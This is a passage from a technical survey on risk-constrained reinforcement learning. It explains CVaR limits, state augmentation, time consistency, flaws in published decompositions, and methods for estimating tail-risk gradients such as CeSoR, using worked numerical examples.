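A measure of risk can enter the objective, for instance as $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\rho(C)$, or a constraint, $\rho(C) \leq d$. Let $\rho$ be the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose policy A has a return of 150 and a CVaR of 100, while policy B has a return of 100 and a CVaR of 20. Under the objective, A scores $150 - 100\lambda$ and B scores $100 - 20\lambda$, so B is preferred if $\lambda$ is above 0.625. If A's return rises to 1,000, B is preferred only if $\lambda$ is above 11.25. For any fixed $\lambda$, a large enough return can outweigh any amount of harm. A constraint with $d = 25$ rules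 out A regardless of its return.

Penalizing harm in the reward makes sense when reward and harm are measured in the same units and someone is willing to exchange one for the other, as with a trading agent whose profits and losses are both money. Harm to people usually calls for a constraint, because it is easier to set a limit on harm than to decide how much reward would justify it. Tangri and Calliess add that finding the right penalty by trial and error may take too many resources, and that fixing one in advance may produce an unsafe policy or one that cannot learn.

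Constraints have their own weaknesses. García and Fernández note that the threshold can easily be too permissive or too strict. If it is too strict, no policy may satisfy it, whereas a penalised objective can always rank the available policies. A constraint also gives no credit for doing better than the limit. If the limit is above 24, policies with CVaRs of 24 and 2 both satisfy it, and the one with the higher return is preferred.

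Rockafellar argues that there is no conceptual difference between the objective and the constraints, because one can always move an objective into the constraints by minimising a new variable $y$ subject to the old objective being at most $y$. On this view, it is inconsistent to treat one uncertain quantity by its average and another by its tail only because one is in the objective and the other is in a constraint. Rockafellar calls constraints on averages "generally ridiculous" where the safety of a structure is at stake, and considers averages suitable mainly for long-run operation in which ups and downs cancel out.

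Return and harm can reasonably be treated differently. A delivery company's income averages out over thousands of trips, but the other trips don't make up for an injury on one of them. Chow and colleagues therefore keep the expected value in the objective and limit a separate cost with a CVaR or chance constraint. If a single poor return could be ruinous, for example by bankrupting a firm, the objective also needs a tail measure.

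Wang and colleagues distinguish static risk, which applies a risk measure once to the whole episode's total cost, from iterated risk, which applies it again at every step to all the cost still to come. Take an episode of two steps, each with an independent 10% chance of costing 100. The static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 110, because the worst 10% of outcomes consist of a 1% chance of costing 200 and a 9% chance of costing 100. The iterated version gives $100 + 100 = 200$, as if both accidents were certain. Iterated risk is easier to optimise, but its value is harder to interpret and can be too cautious in some problems and too lax in others.

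*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* uses a third approach, measuring the tail over individual steps. This detects severe harm at a single step but not harm that accumulates over an episode. Without discounting, a policy that is in a hazard for 100 of 1,000 steps in every episode has the same distribution of step costs as one that is there for all 1,000 steps in every tenth episode and never in the others, but their episodic CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.1$ are 100 and 1,000. The static measure fits a budget on episodic cost because it applies to the total cost of an episode.

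| Kind of harm | Example | Measure | Where it goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, frequent, evens out over many runs | energy use, wear on tyres | mean | objective, or a constraint if there is a budget |
| Varies in size, with bad episodes that matter in themselves | time spent in a hazard | CVaR | constraint |
| The same, but ordinary episodes also do harm | noise or pollution with occasional peaks | mixture of mean and CVaR, or a limit on each | constraint |
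| All or nothing | collision, loss of the robot | chance constraint on the event | constraint |
| Rare, and far larger than the usual harm | explosion, grid collapse | separate chance constraint, or CVaR at a much smaller $\alpha$ | constraint, beside the everyday limit |
| Grows out of proportion to its size | losses that threaten a firm's survival | entropic, with $\beta$ fitted to stated trade-offs in fixed units | objective |
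| Bounded disturbances of unknown probability | tracking a set path in wind of limited strength | worst case | constraint, if some policy can meet it |

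## Writing the constraint so that a policy can meet it

To use a limit such as $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \leq 25$, the designer has to decide how long an episode lasts and whether late costs count as much as early ones, then check that some policy can meet the limit. Under a tail limit, the policy also needs to observe the cost accumulated so far in the episode, because the best action can depend on it.

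### The tail share and the budget

Tangri and Calliess note that a policy whose CVaR at tail share $\alpha$ is within the budget $d$ also meets the chance constraint at the same level. A CVaR limit of 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$ therefore implies that at least nine episodes in ten cost no more than 25.

*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) uses a small gambling problem to show that the choice of $\alpha$ can change behaviour completely. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning the stake. Bäuerle and Ott computed the policy with the best average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, for twelve values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.877$, where the criterion is close to the plain mean, the gambler bets everything each time and ends with either 160 units or, with 67% probability, nothing. At $\alpha =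 0.025$, the gambler never bets and keeps the 5 units.

Some pairs of $\alpha$ and $d$ are impossible to meet. If 10% of episodes start with an unavoidable accident costing 100, every policy has a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of at least 100, so none can meet a budget of 25. A policy with no other costs has a CVaR of $10/\alpha$ for $\alpha \geq 0.1$, so it meets that budget only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.4. Convergence proofs usually assume that the constraint can be met. Chow and colleagues, for example, assume that some policy has a CVaR strictly below $d$. A designer can check for this problem by training a policy to minimise cost alone and measuring its CVaR. If the result is far above $d$, the designer probably has to raise $d$, raise $\alpha$ or make the environment safer.

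### The length of an episode

A budget on episodic cost means little without the length of the episode. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of touching a hazard on each step, independently of other steps, and each touch costs 1. Over 1,000 steps, its mean cost is 10 and its $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is about 16. Over 10,000 steps, the mean is 100 but the CVaR is only about 118, because random variation grows more slowly than the mean. A designer who lengthens the episodes tenfold and raises the budget from 16 to 160 therefore loosens the limit, allowing the robot to touch hazards about 40% more often.

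Episodes that end early cause a different problem, because they leave less time for cost to accumulate. In the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps but can end sooner. If a running robot falls over at step 50, the episode ends and the robot accumulates no further cost for breaking the speed limit. If falling is itself harmful, the cost function needs a separate cost for it.

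### Discounted and undiscounted cost

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same violation counts for less and less the later it happens:

| Step of a violation costing 100 | Weight | Discounted cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.66 |
| 900 | 0.00012 | 0.012 |

If one episode in ten has this violation at step 500 and the others cost nothing, the $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 100 for total cost and 0.66 for discounted cost. The violation would have to cost about 3,800 for the $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of discounted cost to reach 25.

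Lowering the budget doesn't fix this, because the discounted cost still depends on when the costs occur. A total of 25, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, has a discounted value of about 2.5. If that is the budget, an episode with a cost of 1 on each of the first 25 steps and none afterwards fails, because its discounted cost is 22. The same budget allows an episode with a cost of 1 on each of the last 300 steps, which has a discounted cost of 0.08 but a total twelve times the original budget.

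Whether to discount cost depends on the application. Chow and colleagues discount it in their CVaR constraint, on the grounds that current costs matter more in finance and marketing. They leave it undiscounted in their chance constraint, because in engineering a future threat is often as important as a present one. If training discounts cost but evaluation doesn't, as in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, a policy can look safe during training and still fail the evaluation.

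*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) discounts reward but cancels the discount on cost by dividing each penalty at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this multiplies a penalty at step 500 by about 150, which can make training unstable. When episodes have a time limit, the total cost is finite even without a discount, so the simplest choice is not to discount it.

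### Why a tail limit needs memory

A delivery robot's first leg costs 0 or 20, with equal probability. The robot then reaches a junction where a shortcut costs 25 and brings extra reward, while a detour costs 5. The limit is $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \leq 25$. If the robot remembers what the first leg cost, it can take the shortcut after a cost of 0 and the detour after a cost of 20, so every episode costs exactly 25.

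A robot that sees only the junction has to treat both cases alike. If it takes the shortcut with probability $q$, a fraction $q/2$ of episodes cost 45. An expensive start followed by the detour already costs 25, so any $q$ above 0 pushes the CVaR over the limit, and the robot can never use the shortcut. If the limit of 25 were on the mean instead, memory would make no difference, because the robot without memory could take the shortcut half the time, as often as the robot with memory, and have the same mean cost of 25.

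Bäuerle and Ott worked out what the policy has to remember. They start from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Writing its threshold as $\eta$, since $t$ now counts steps, they swap the order of the two minimisations:

$$\inf_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} \inf_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big] \Big\} .$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the inner problem charges the agent only for cost above the threshold. To act well, the agent needs to know how much of the threshold is left. Bäuerle and Ott therefore add this amount to the state:

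$$\eta_0 = \eta, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, each cost is subtracted from the threshold as it occurs. At the junction, an expensive first leg has reduced a threshold of 25 to 5, and the shortcut would exceed it by 20. Bäuerle and Ott prove that a policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s_t, \eta_t)$ does as well as one that uses the whole history. This state augmentation turns the inner problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can handle.

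Dividing by $\gamma$ compensates for the falling weight of later costs. If the agent incurs no cost, a threshold of 25 grows to about 3,800 by step 500 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which is an awkward input for a neural network. Tangri and Calliess avoid this growth by storing the discounted cost so far and the current weight $\gamma^t$ as two numbers. With a time limit, the agent may also need to know how many steps remain. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) adds the running cost and the current step to the state.

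The right threshold $\eta$ still has to be found, and trying each value means solving a whole decision problem. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the function to minimise is generally not convex, so a search can settle on the wrong value. When the limit $d$ applies to a non-negative cost, the search is narrower because only values of $\eta$ between 0 and $d$ can satisfy it. Chow and colleagues instead update $\eta$ and the policy together by gradient steps during training. Adding accumulated cost to the state remains standard, for example in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), which covers static risk measures.

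### Putting the budget into the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, track the remaining budget and aim for a stricter guarantee, that no episode exceeds $d$ except with probability zero. The name stands for "safety augmented". Their extra state variable follows

$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/d}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost, which they set to 1 in all their Sauté experiments. With that setting, $z_t$ is the fraction of the budget still unspent. As long as $z_t \geq 0$ the agent receives its normal reward, and once $z_t$ is negative it receives a fixed penalty $n$ on every step instead.

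Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this altered problem needs only the current state and $z_t$, and that as $n$ grows, the optimal values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. If some policy has finite cost there, the best one also solves the original problem with the strict guarantee. Such a policy has a CVaR within $d$ at every $\alpha$. Meeting a CVaR limit at a single $\alpha$ does not ensure the strict guarantee. For example, a limit of 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$ allows a cost of 100 in one episode out of forty, whereas Sauté RL aims to allow no such episodes.

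These changes are all to the environment, so they work with almost any learning algorithm. They also let one policy work for several budgets, because the budget is a starting value ($z_0 = d$, in units of cost). Sootla and colleagues trained policies on a budget of 60 and tested them on 40 and 80. The policies performed about as well as ones trained for those budgets, except in some outlying episodes. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 avoided these outliers.

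Without the extra variable, the agent on a double pendulum became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. On a simpler pendulum task, removing the variable reduced performance only slightly. Sootla and colleagues explain that those episodes all started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget was similar at any given time and the agent had little to gain from observing it.

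In practice $n$ has to be finite. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget on the double pendulum, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. Because the agent receives the penalty once per step, it incurs little penalty if it runs out of budget near the end of an episode. As under a chance constraint, an agent that has exceeded its budget has no reason to limit further harm. Tetteh and Fleming tested the idea on tasks with dense hazards, where it failed to bring the tail of the cost within budget.

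Jiang and colleagues show that different penalties lead to different constraints, even though the extra state variable is the same:

| Penalty for an episode with $C > d$ | Constraint the best policy solves |
| --- | --- |
| the same total, whenever the budget runs out | chance constraint |
| proportional to the excess, $C - d$ | limit on the average excess, $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)_+]$ |
| infinite | no episode over budget |

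The limit on average excess is similar to a CVaR limit but isn't the same. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, an average excess of $b$ guarantees a CVaR of at most $d + b/\alpha$. With $d = 25$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, an average excess of 1 guarantees only that the CVaR is at most 35. The designer also can't choose the chance of an excess or the average excess directly. Both depend on the size of the penalty, and finding the right size takes trial and error.

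### When the best plan changes midway

For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of reaching a bad state, which costs 100. Otherwise it reaches a good state, where it can accept a sure cost of 10 or take a gamble with a 90% chance of costing 0 and a 10% chance of costing 50.

| | Sure cost | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ from the start | 100 | 100 |
| Mean from the start | 19 | 14.5 |
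| $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ from the good state | 10 | 50 |

Measured from the start of an episode, the worst tenth of episodes all pass through the bad state, so the choice in the good state does not affect CVaR. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, which has the lower mean cost. But if it reaches the good state and applies the same criterion from there, it prefers the sure cost.

The criterion is therefore time-inconsistent. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, requires that an optimal decision not depend on scenarios that the decision maker already knows cannot happen. The gamble is optimal only because of the bad state, which the agent has by then avoided. Rudloff, Street and Valladão, in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, use a more practical definition, in which a policy is time-consistent if and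 only if the agent will carry out its planned decisions.

### Committing to the first plan

One response is to keep the criterion set at the start of the episode, as state augmentation does. In the example, any threshold from 50 to 100 is optimal for the gamble. An agent in the good state still has at least 50 of the threshold left, which covers even the gamble's worse outcome, so the agent carries out its plan. Bäuerle and Ott describe this as a time-consistent reading of CVaR, in which the decision maker fixes the threshold instead of the tail share. A trained network that receives $\eta_t$ as an input follows the plan automatically. The inconsistency returns if a planner recomputes the policy midway and resets $\alpha$ to 0.1.

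The drawback of commitment is that the agent can look reckless to someone who starts watching in the middle of an episode. If a limit of 25 applied from the good state onwards, the gamble would fail with a CVaR of 50. Commitment also affects episodes that have gone badly, because once the agent has used up its threshold, every further unit of cost counts the same. The agent is then indifferent between a sure cost of 10 and a 10% chance of a cost of 100.

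### Nesting the risk measure

The other response is to use iterated risk, also called nested or dynamic risk, which has the form

$$\rho_0\big(c_0 + \rho_1(c_1 + \rho_2(c_2 + \cdots))\big),$$

where each $\rho_t$ is a one-step risk measure such as CVaR. According to Çavuş and Ruszczyński, in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, Ruszczyński derived this form from two requirements, monotonicity and time consistency. If each $\rho_t$ depends on the past only through the current state, the agent can plan backwards from the end with

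$$V_t(s) = \min_a \rho\big(c_t + V_{t+1}(s')\big),$$

and it needs no memory of past cost. In the example, the nested criterion with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the good state a value of 10 for the sure cost and 50 for the gamble. The agent plans to take the sure cost and later does so. Its mean cost is 19 instead of 14.5.

The main drawback is that a limit on nested risk is hard to relate to episodic cost. Shapiro notes that the combined measure is generally difficult even to write explicitly. The gap between nested and static CVaR is already large over two steps and grows with episode length. If each of 100 steps has an independent 10% chance of costing 1, the nested value at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100, while the CVaR of the total cost is about 15.5.

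Nested risk can also be too low. Suppose that 9% of episodes reach a state costing 100, and in the others there is a 1% chance of a cost of 1,000. The nested value is 100, because the good state by itself has a CVaR of $1{,}000 \times 0.01/0.1 = 100$. The CVaR of the total is

$$\frac{0.0091 \times 1{,}000 + 0.09 \times 100}{0.1} = 181 .$$

A policy could therefore satisfy a nested limit of 100 and have a true tail cost almost twice as high.

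No other tail measure avoids the conflict. *Membership Conditions* reports a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer that, among measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the total cost, only entropic risk allows consistent updates, under mild technical conditions. In the example, entropic risk ranks the gamble as better at $\beta = 0.01$ and the sure cost as better at $\beta = 0.1$, and each ranking is the same at the start and in the good state. But a designer who chooses entropic risk for its consistency must accept that it depends on the unit of cost.

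Committing to a policy at the start is the better fit for a budget on total episodic cost, because the designer then limits the same quantity that will later be tested. Nested risk suits systems that replan as they go, where each new plan must be justified on its own.

### Decompositions that give the wrong answer

Another kind of augmentation stores a changing tail share instead of accumulated cost. It treats CVaR as the expected cost under the worst permitted reweighting of outcomes. One can apply the reweighting step by step and, as in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), multiply the current tail share by the factor for each new state. In the gamble example, the reweighting makes the bad state ten times as likely, so its tail share becomes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. The tail share stays between 0 and 1 whatever the units of cost, and researchers believed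 that a single computation would give the best policy for every $\alpha$.

Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone (2015) built a planning algorithm on this idea in *Risk-sensitive and robust decision-making*. Several later papers adopted the algorithm, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can give the wrong answer no matter how finely it divides the range of tail shares.

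Their counterexample has a single decision. Subtracting their rewards from 100 turns it into a problem about costs, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Half of the episodes start in a state that costs 90 whatever the agent does. The others start in a state with a safe action, which costs 100, and a risky one, which costs 150 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The safe action gives a CVaR of 100. The risky action gives

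$$\frac{0.2 \times 150 + 0.3 \times 90}{0.5} = 114 .$$

Mixing the two doesn't help, so the best possible CVaR is 100. The decomposition gives 96.

The error comes from swapping the order of two steps. CVaR is calculated by fixing a policy and then finding the worst reweighting for it. The algorithm instead fixes the reweighting first and lets the agent choose its best action in response. The agent doesn't have this advantage in reality, so any error in the result is optimistic. With a limit of 98, the algorithm would report that the constraint is achievable when no policy can meet it.

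Hau and colleagues also show that a similar decomposition works for VaR, both for evaluating a policy and for finding the best one. The inner step for VaR is a maximisation over reward, like the choice of policy, so the order of the two doesn't matter. For entropic value at risk, a coherent measure related to entropic risk, they show that a published decomposition fails even for evaluating a fixed policy. Methods that store accumulated cost, including those of Bäuerle and Ott and of Chow and colleagues, do not have this error. The CVaR decomposition remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy, so a designer can use it to check a planner's answer. It gives 100 for the safe action and 114 for the risky one, and neither matches the 96 the planner reported.

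## Estimating the tail and its gradient from sampled episodes

During training, an algorithm uses a finite batch of episodes to estimate CVaR and to work out how to change the policy. Suppose ten episodes have costs of 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 60 and 90. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the tail is the worst two episodes, so CVaR is $(60+90)/2 = 75$, while the mean is 20.

### Why minimising over a threshold gives CVaR

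In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, CVaR is the lowest value, over all thresholds $\eta$, of

$$G(\eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big].$$

If $\eta$ rises by a small amount, the first term rises by the same amount. The excess of every episode above the threshold shrinks by that amount too, so the slope of $G$ is $1 - \mathbb{P}(C > \eta)/\alpha$. It is negative while more than a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceeds $\eta$ and positive once fewer do. $G$ is therefore lowest at VaR. Subtracting VaR from every cost in the tail and adding it back shows that this lowest value is CVaR:

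$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}\big(F_C^{-1}(u) - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big)\,du = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)_+\big].$$

The second equality holds because costs outside the tail are at most VaR and have no excess. For the ten costs:

| Threshold $\eta$ | Average excess | Average excess / 0.2 | $G(\eta)$ |
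| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 14 | 70 | 80 |
| 20 | 11 | 55 | 75 |
| 60 | 3 | 15 | 75 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

When the threshold is between 10 and 20, three episodes in ten exceed it, so the slope of $G$ is $1 - 0.3/0.2 = -0.5$ and $G$ falls from 80 to 75. When the threshold is between 20 and 60, two in ten exceed it, so $G$ is flat.

A badly chosen threshold can only overstate CVaR, which is the safer error when enforcing a limit. But fitting the threshold to the same batch used to estimate CVaR makes the estimate slightly too low on average, because minimizing over the threshold also fits the noise in the batch.

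### The gradient of CVaR

Changing the policy parameters $\theta$ changes how likely the bad episodes are and also where the tail begins. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, found a formula that accounts for both. Let $f_\theta(c)$ be the probability density of episodic cost, and write $\nu$ for VaR. By definition,

$$\alpha = \int_\nu^\infty f_\theta(c)\,dc, \qquad \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \int_\nu^\infty c\,f_\theta(c)\,dc .$$

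Differentiating both equations gives

$$0 = \int_\nu^\infty \nabla_\theta f_\theta\,dc - f_\theta(\nu)\nabla_\theta \nu, \qquad \alpha\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \int_\nu^\infty c\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta\,dc - \nu f_\theta(\nu)\nabla_\theta\nu .$$

The first equation gives the value of $f_\theta(\nu)\nabla_\theta\nu$, the effect of the moving boundary. Substituting it into the second leaves $\int_\nu^\infty (c-\nu)\nabla_\theta f_\theta\,dc$. The log-derivative identity then turns this integral into an average over episodes, as it does for the ordinary policy gradient:

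$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(C(\tau)-\nu)_+ \sum_t g_t\Big],$$

where $g_t$ is again the gradient of the log-probability of the action at step $t$. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula leads to the same result, because $G$ is flat at its minimum and one can hold the threshold fixed while differentiating.

The gradient estimate replaces $\nu$ with a threshold taken from the batch and averages over the episodes. With a threshold of 20 on the ten costs, the episodes costing 60 and 90 get weights of 40 and 70, and the rest get zero. Tamar and colleagues use the $\lceil\alpha N\rceil$-th worst cost as the threshold, which is 60 here, so the worst episode gets a weight of 30 and all the others get zero. The choice of threshold matters less in large batches, where neighbouring costs are closer together.

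Applying the ordinary policy gradient to only the worst episodes, with weights of 60 and 90, is simpler but can give a badly wrong gradient. Over all episodes, $\sum_t g_t$ averages to zero, so subtracting a constant from the cost doesn't change the expected gradient. Over the tail alone, the sum generally doesn't average to zero. If the robot takes the shortcut through the crowd, which costs 100, with probability $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, every episode in the tail uses the shortcut, so the naive gradient is $100 \times (1-p) = 80$. The true gradient is zero, because CVaR stays at 100 when $p$ changes slightly.

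The proof assumes continuous, bounded costs, but episodic costs are often counts. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of smooth noise, and had no trouble with discrete scores in their experiments. The estimated gradient has a bias of order $N^{-1/2}$, so the batch must keep growing, though slowly, to guarantee convergence to a local optimum. One schedule that works is $(\log i)^4$ episodes at update $i$, which is about 2,300 at the thousandth update.

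They tested the method on Tetris at $\alpha = 0.05$, with 1,000 games per update and extra points for clearing several lines at once. The resulting policy had a lower average score than one trained to maximize the average, but did better in its worst games. It mostly avoided deep wells, which are narrow gaps that earn extra points when filled but make the stack dangerously high.

### How many episodes carry information

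Only about $\alpha N$ of $N$ episodes affect the estimated gradient. That is 20 episodes in a batch of 400 at $\alpha = 0.05$, and two in a batch of 200 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

Tangri and Calliess calculate the resulting noise as relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the squared size of what it estimates. They compare CVaR with two other ways of limiting the tail. One uses an indicator that is 1 if an episode's cost exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The other uses Cantelli's inequality, which depends on the mean and mean square of cost. Let $p$ now be the probability of exceeding the budget and $f$ the probability of incurring any cost at all.

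| Estimator | Episodes that contribute | Expected number | Relative variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | cost above $d$ | $pN$ | of order $1/(pN)$ |
| CVaR | cost above VaR | $\alpha N$ | of order $1/(\alpha N)$ |
| Moments | cost above 0 | $fN$ | of order $1/(fN)$ |

These rates apply to both the constraint value and its gradient, for unbiased estimates from independent episodes without a critic. Tangri and Calliess also make four assumptions:

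- The budget and VaR are positive, and no probability sits exactly at VaR.
- Among the episodes that contribute, the mean square of each contribution is at most a fixed multiple of its squared mean.
- The two terms of the moment-based constraint don't nearly cancel.
- The distance from the limit stays in proportion to the part of the constraint that comes from samples.

The last assumption matters for CVaR. If costs have a maximum and the distance from the limit is fixed, CVaR can become easier to estimate as $\alpha$ shrinks. Its gradient does not become easier to estimate, because the relative variance of the gradient estimate is at least $(1-\alpha)/(\alpha N)$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ with 100 episodes, this bound is 0.99, so the noise is at least about as large as the gradient.

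The moments have an advantage only if cost is dense, meaning $f > \alpha$. An agent that uses some battery power in every episode has $f = 1$, so every episode contributes to the moment estimates. The 90/10 policy has $f = 0.1$, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the moments and CVaR depend on the same tenth of episodes. Tangri and Calliess checked the prediction on IcyLake, a $4 \times 4$ grid with a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. As $\alpha$ shrank, relative variance grew for the indicator and CVaR but stayed flat for the moments, even though these estimators used a critic.

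Dense cost doesn't make the moment estimates reliable if the rare episodes are extreme. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1 in almost every episode and 10,000 in one out of 4,000. Then $f = 1$, but nearly all of the mean square, about 25,000, comes from the rare episodes. The relative variance of its estimate is about $4{,}000/N$, so a batch of 1,000 episodes is still far too small. The rate $1/(fN)$ omits the factor of 4,000. The moments also give a stricter limit than CVaR, which Tangri and Calliess accept in their moment-based algorithm, Canary, in exchange for steadier estimates.

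### Blindness to success

A CVaR gradient can also be exactly zero when the policy is far from safe. For example, the robot that takes the shortcut with probability $p = 0.2$ has a CVaR of 100 at $\alpha = 0.1$, against a budget of 25, but a small reduction in $p$ leaves the costs in the worst tenth of episodes unchanged. In a constrained problem, no penalty on CVaR, however large, then pushes $p$ down, and any extra reward for the shortcut pushes it up. Sampling noise occasionally gives a useful gradient, but fewer than 1% of 100-episode batches contain few enough shortcuts for this to happen.

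Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this flat stretch a tail barrier and the resulting failure to learn from good episodes "blindness to success". They work with returns, so their tail consists of the lowest returns. The papers on remedies described below do the same, and most of them maximise the CVaR of return without setting a budget. Their results therefore show whether an agent finds a cautious strategy, but not whether it stays within a limit.

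Their main example is the Guarded Maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes away an average of 32 points. This route has the better average return, but a longer route around the zone has the better CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$. Early in training, up to 90% of episodes reach neither the guard nor the target, and all of these score $-32$. Every episode in the tail then has a return equal to the threshold, so all the weights are zero.

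Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a share $\beta > \alpha$ of episodes has the same worst return, the chance of escaping within $n$ updates of $N$ episodes each is at most $n e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. With $\beta = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $N = 400$, the bound is below $10^{-7}$ even after a million updates. A bigger batch lowers the bound because it estimates the zero gradient more accurately. In their experiment, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5%, so they had no effect on training.

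### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling generates more bad episodes than would occur naturally and weights the episodes to correct for the difference. If $D_0$ is the real distribution of conditions and $D$ is the one used in training, an episode under conditions $z$ gets the weight $D_0(z)/D(z)$. For example, if the guard is present in 80% of training episodes but only 20% of real ones, episodes with the guard get a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and the others get $0.8/0.2 = 4$, which restores the original averages.

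Tamar and colleagues tried importance sampling on Tetris at $\alpha = 0.01$ with 200 games per update, and training converged more than twice as fast as without it. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) also uses importance sampling, but in a problem with a CVaR constraint, and estimates CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

It is hard to know which conditions are dangerous, especially because they change as the agent learns. Greenberg and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to adjust the sampling distribution during training. Of the 400 episodes in each batch, 80 use the original distribution and 320 use the current sampling distribution. The algorithm uses the 80 to set the threshold for the tail, and they also keep the agent exposed to all conditions. The algorithm then refits the sampling distribution to the conditions of the worst episodes in the batch, using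 at least the worst 20% so that the fit has enough data. It also updates the policy with the weighted gradient.

If the sampler could draw episodes exactly from the tail, the variance of the gradient would fall by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, making up for the episodes that CVaR discards. Real samplers reduce the variance less. Greenberg and colleagues also clip the weights to between $1/5$ and 5 for stability, which introduces bias. For example, a condition sampled twenty times as often as in reality should have a weight of $1/20$, but clipping raises it to $1/5$, so the condition counts four times as much as it should.

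The full method, CeSoR, combines this sampler with a gradually tightened risk level. In a driving game at $\alpha = 0.01$, the agent followed a car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines', and it avoided the rare collisions that occurred with the agent trained on average return. Training with the plain CVaR gradient gave a worse CVaR than training on average return. In a server-allocation task, the plain method always kept eight servers running, whereas CeSoR kept five and added more when demand rose.

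This approach requires the designer to control at least some of the conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator but difficult on a public road. The designer also has to choose which conditions to vary, and oversampling cannot reveal a danger that the chosen distributions leave out.

### Tightening the risk level gradually

Another remedy starts with ordinary training on the average and moves towards the tail. At update $m$ of $M$, CeSoR uses the level

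$$\alpha_m = \max\Big(\alpha,\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Big).$$

In the Guarded Maze, with $M = 250$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this sets the level to 0.525 after 100 updates and 0.05 after 200. The level stays at 0.05 for the last 50 updates so that training can settle.

A high level avoids the barrier because the tail then includes episodes with different outcomes. For the robot at $p = 0.2$, raising the level from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers CVaR from 100 to $100 \times 0.2/0.3 = 67$ and increases the gradient from zero to 53.

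The agent may learn a risky strategy early and keep it. In the Guarded Maze, the schedule alone exposed training to the long route, but the agent still settled on the short one. The sampler alone failed, like the plain method, because training ignored successful episodes. The agent learned the long route only when the two were combined. The schedule lets training use successful episodes, and the sampler makes guards frequent, so the short route looks bad from the start. Starting from a policy trained on average return didn't help, because it only strengthened the preference for the short route.

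### Mixing in an ordinary policy

A driver on an empty road has little reason to behave differently from one who cares only about the average. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, use this observation to reduce what the tail gradient has to learn. Their policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s) + (1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s),$$

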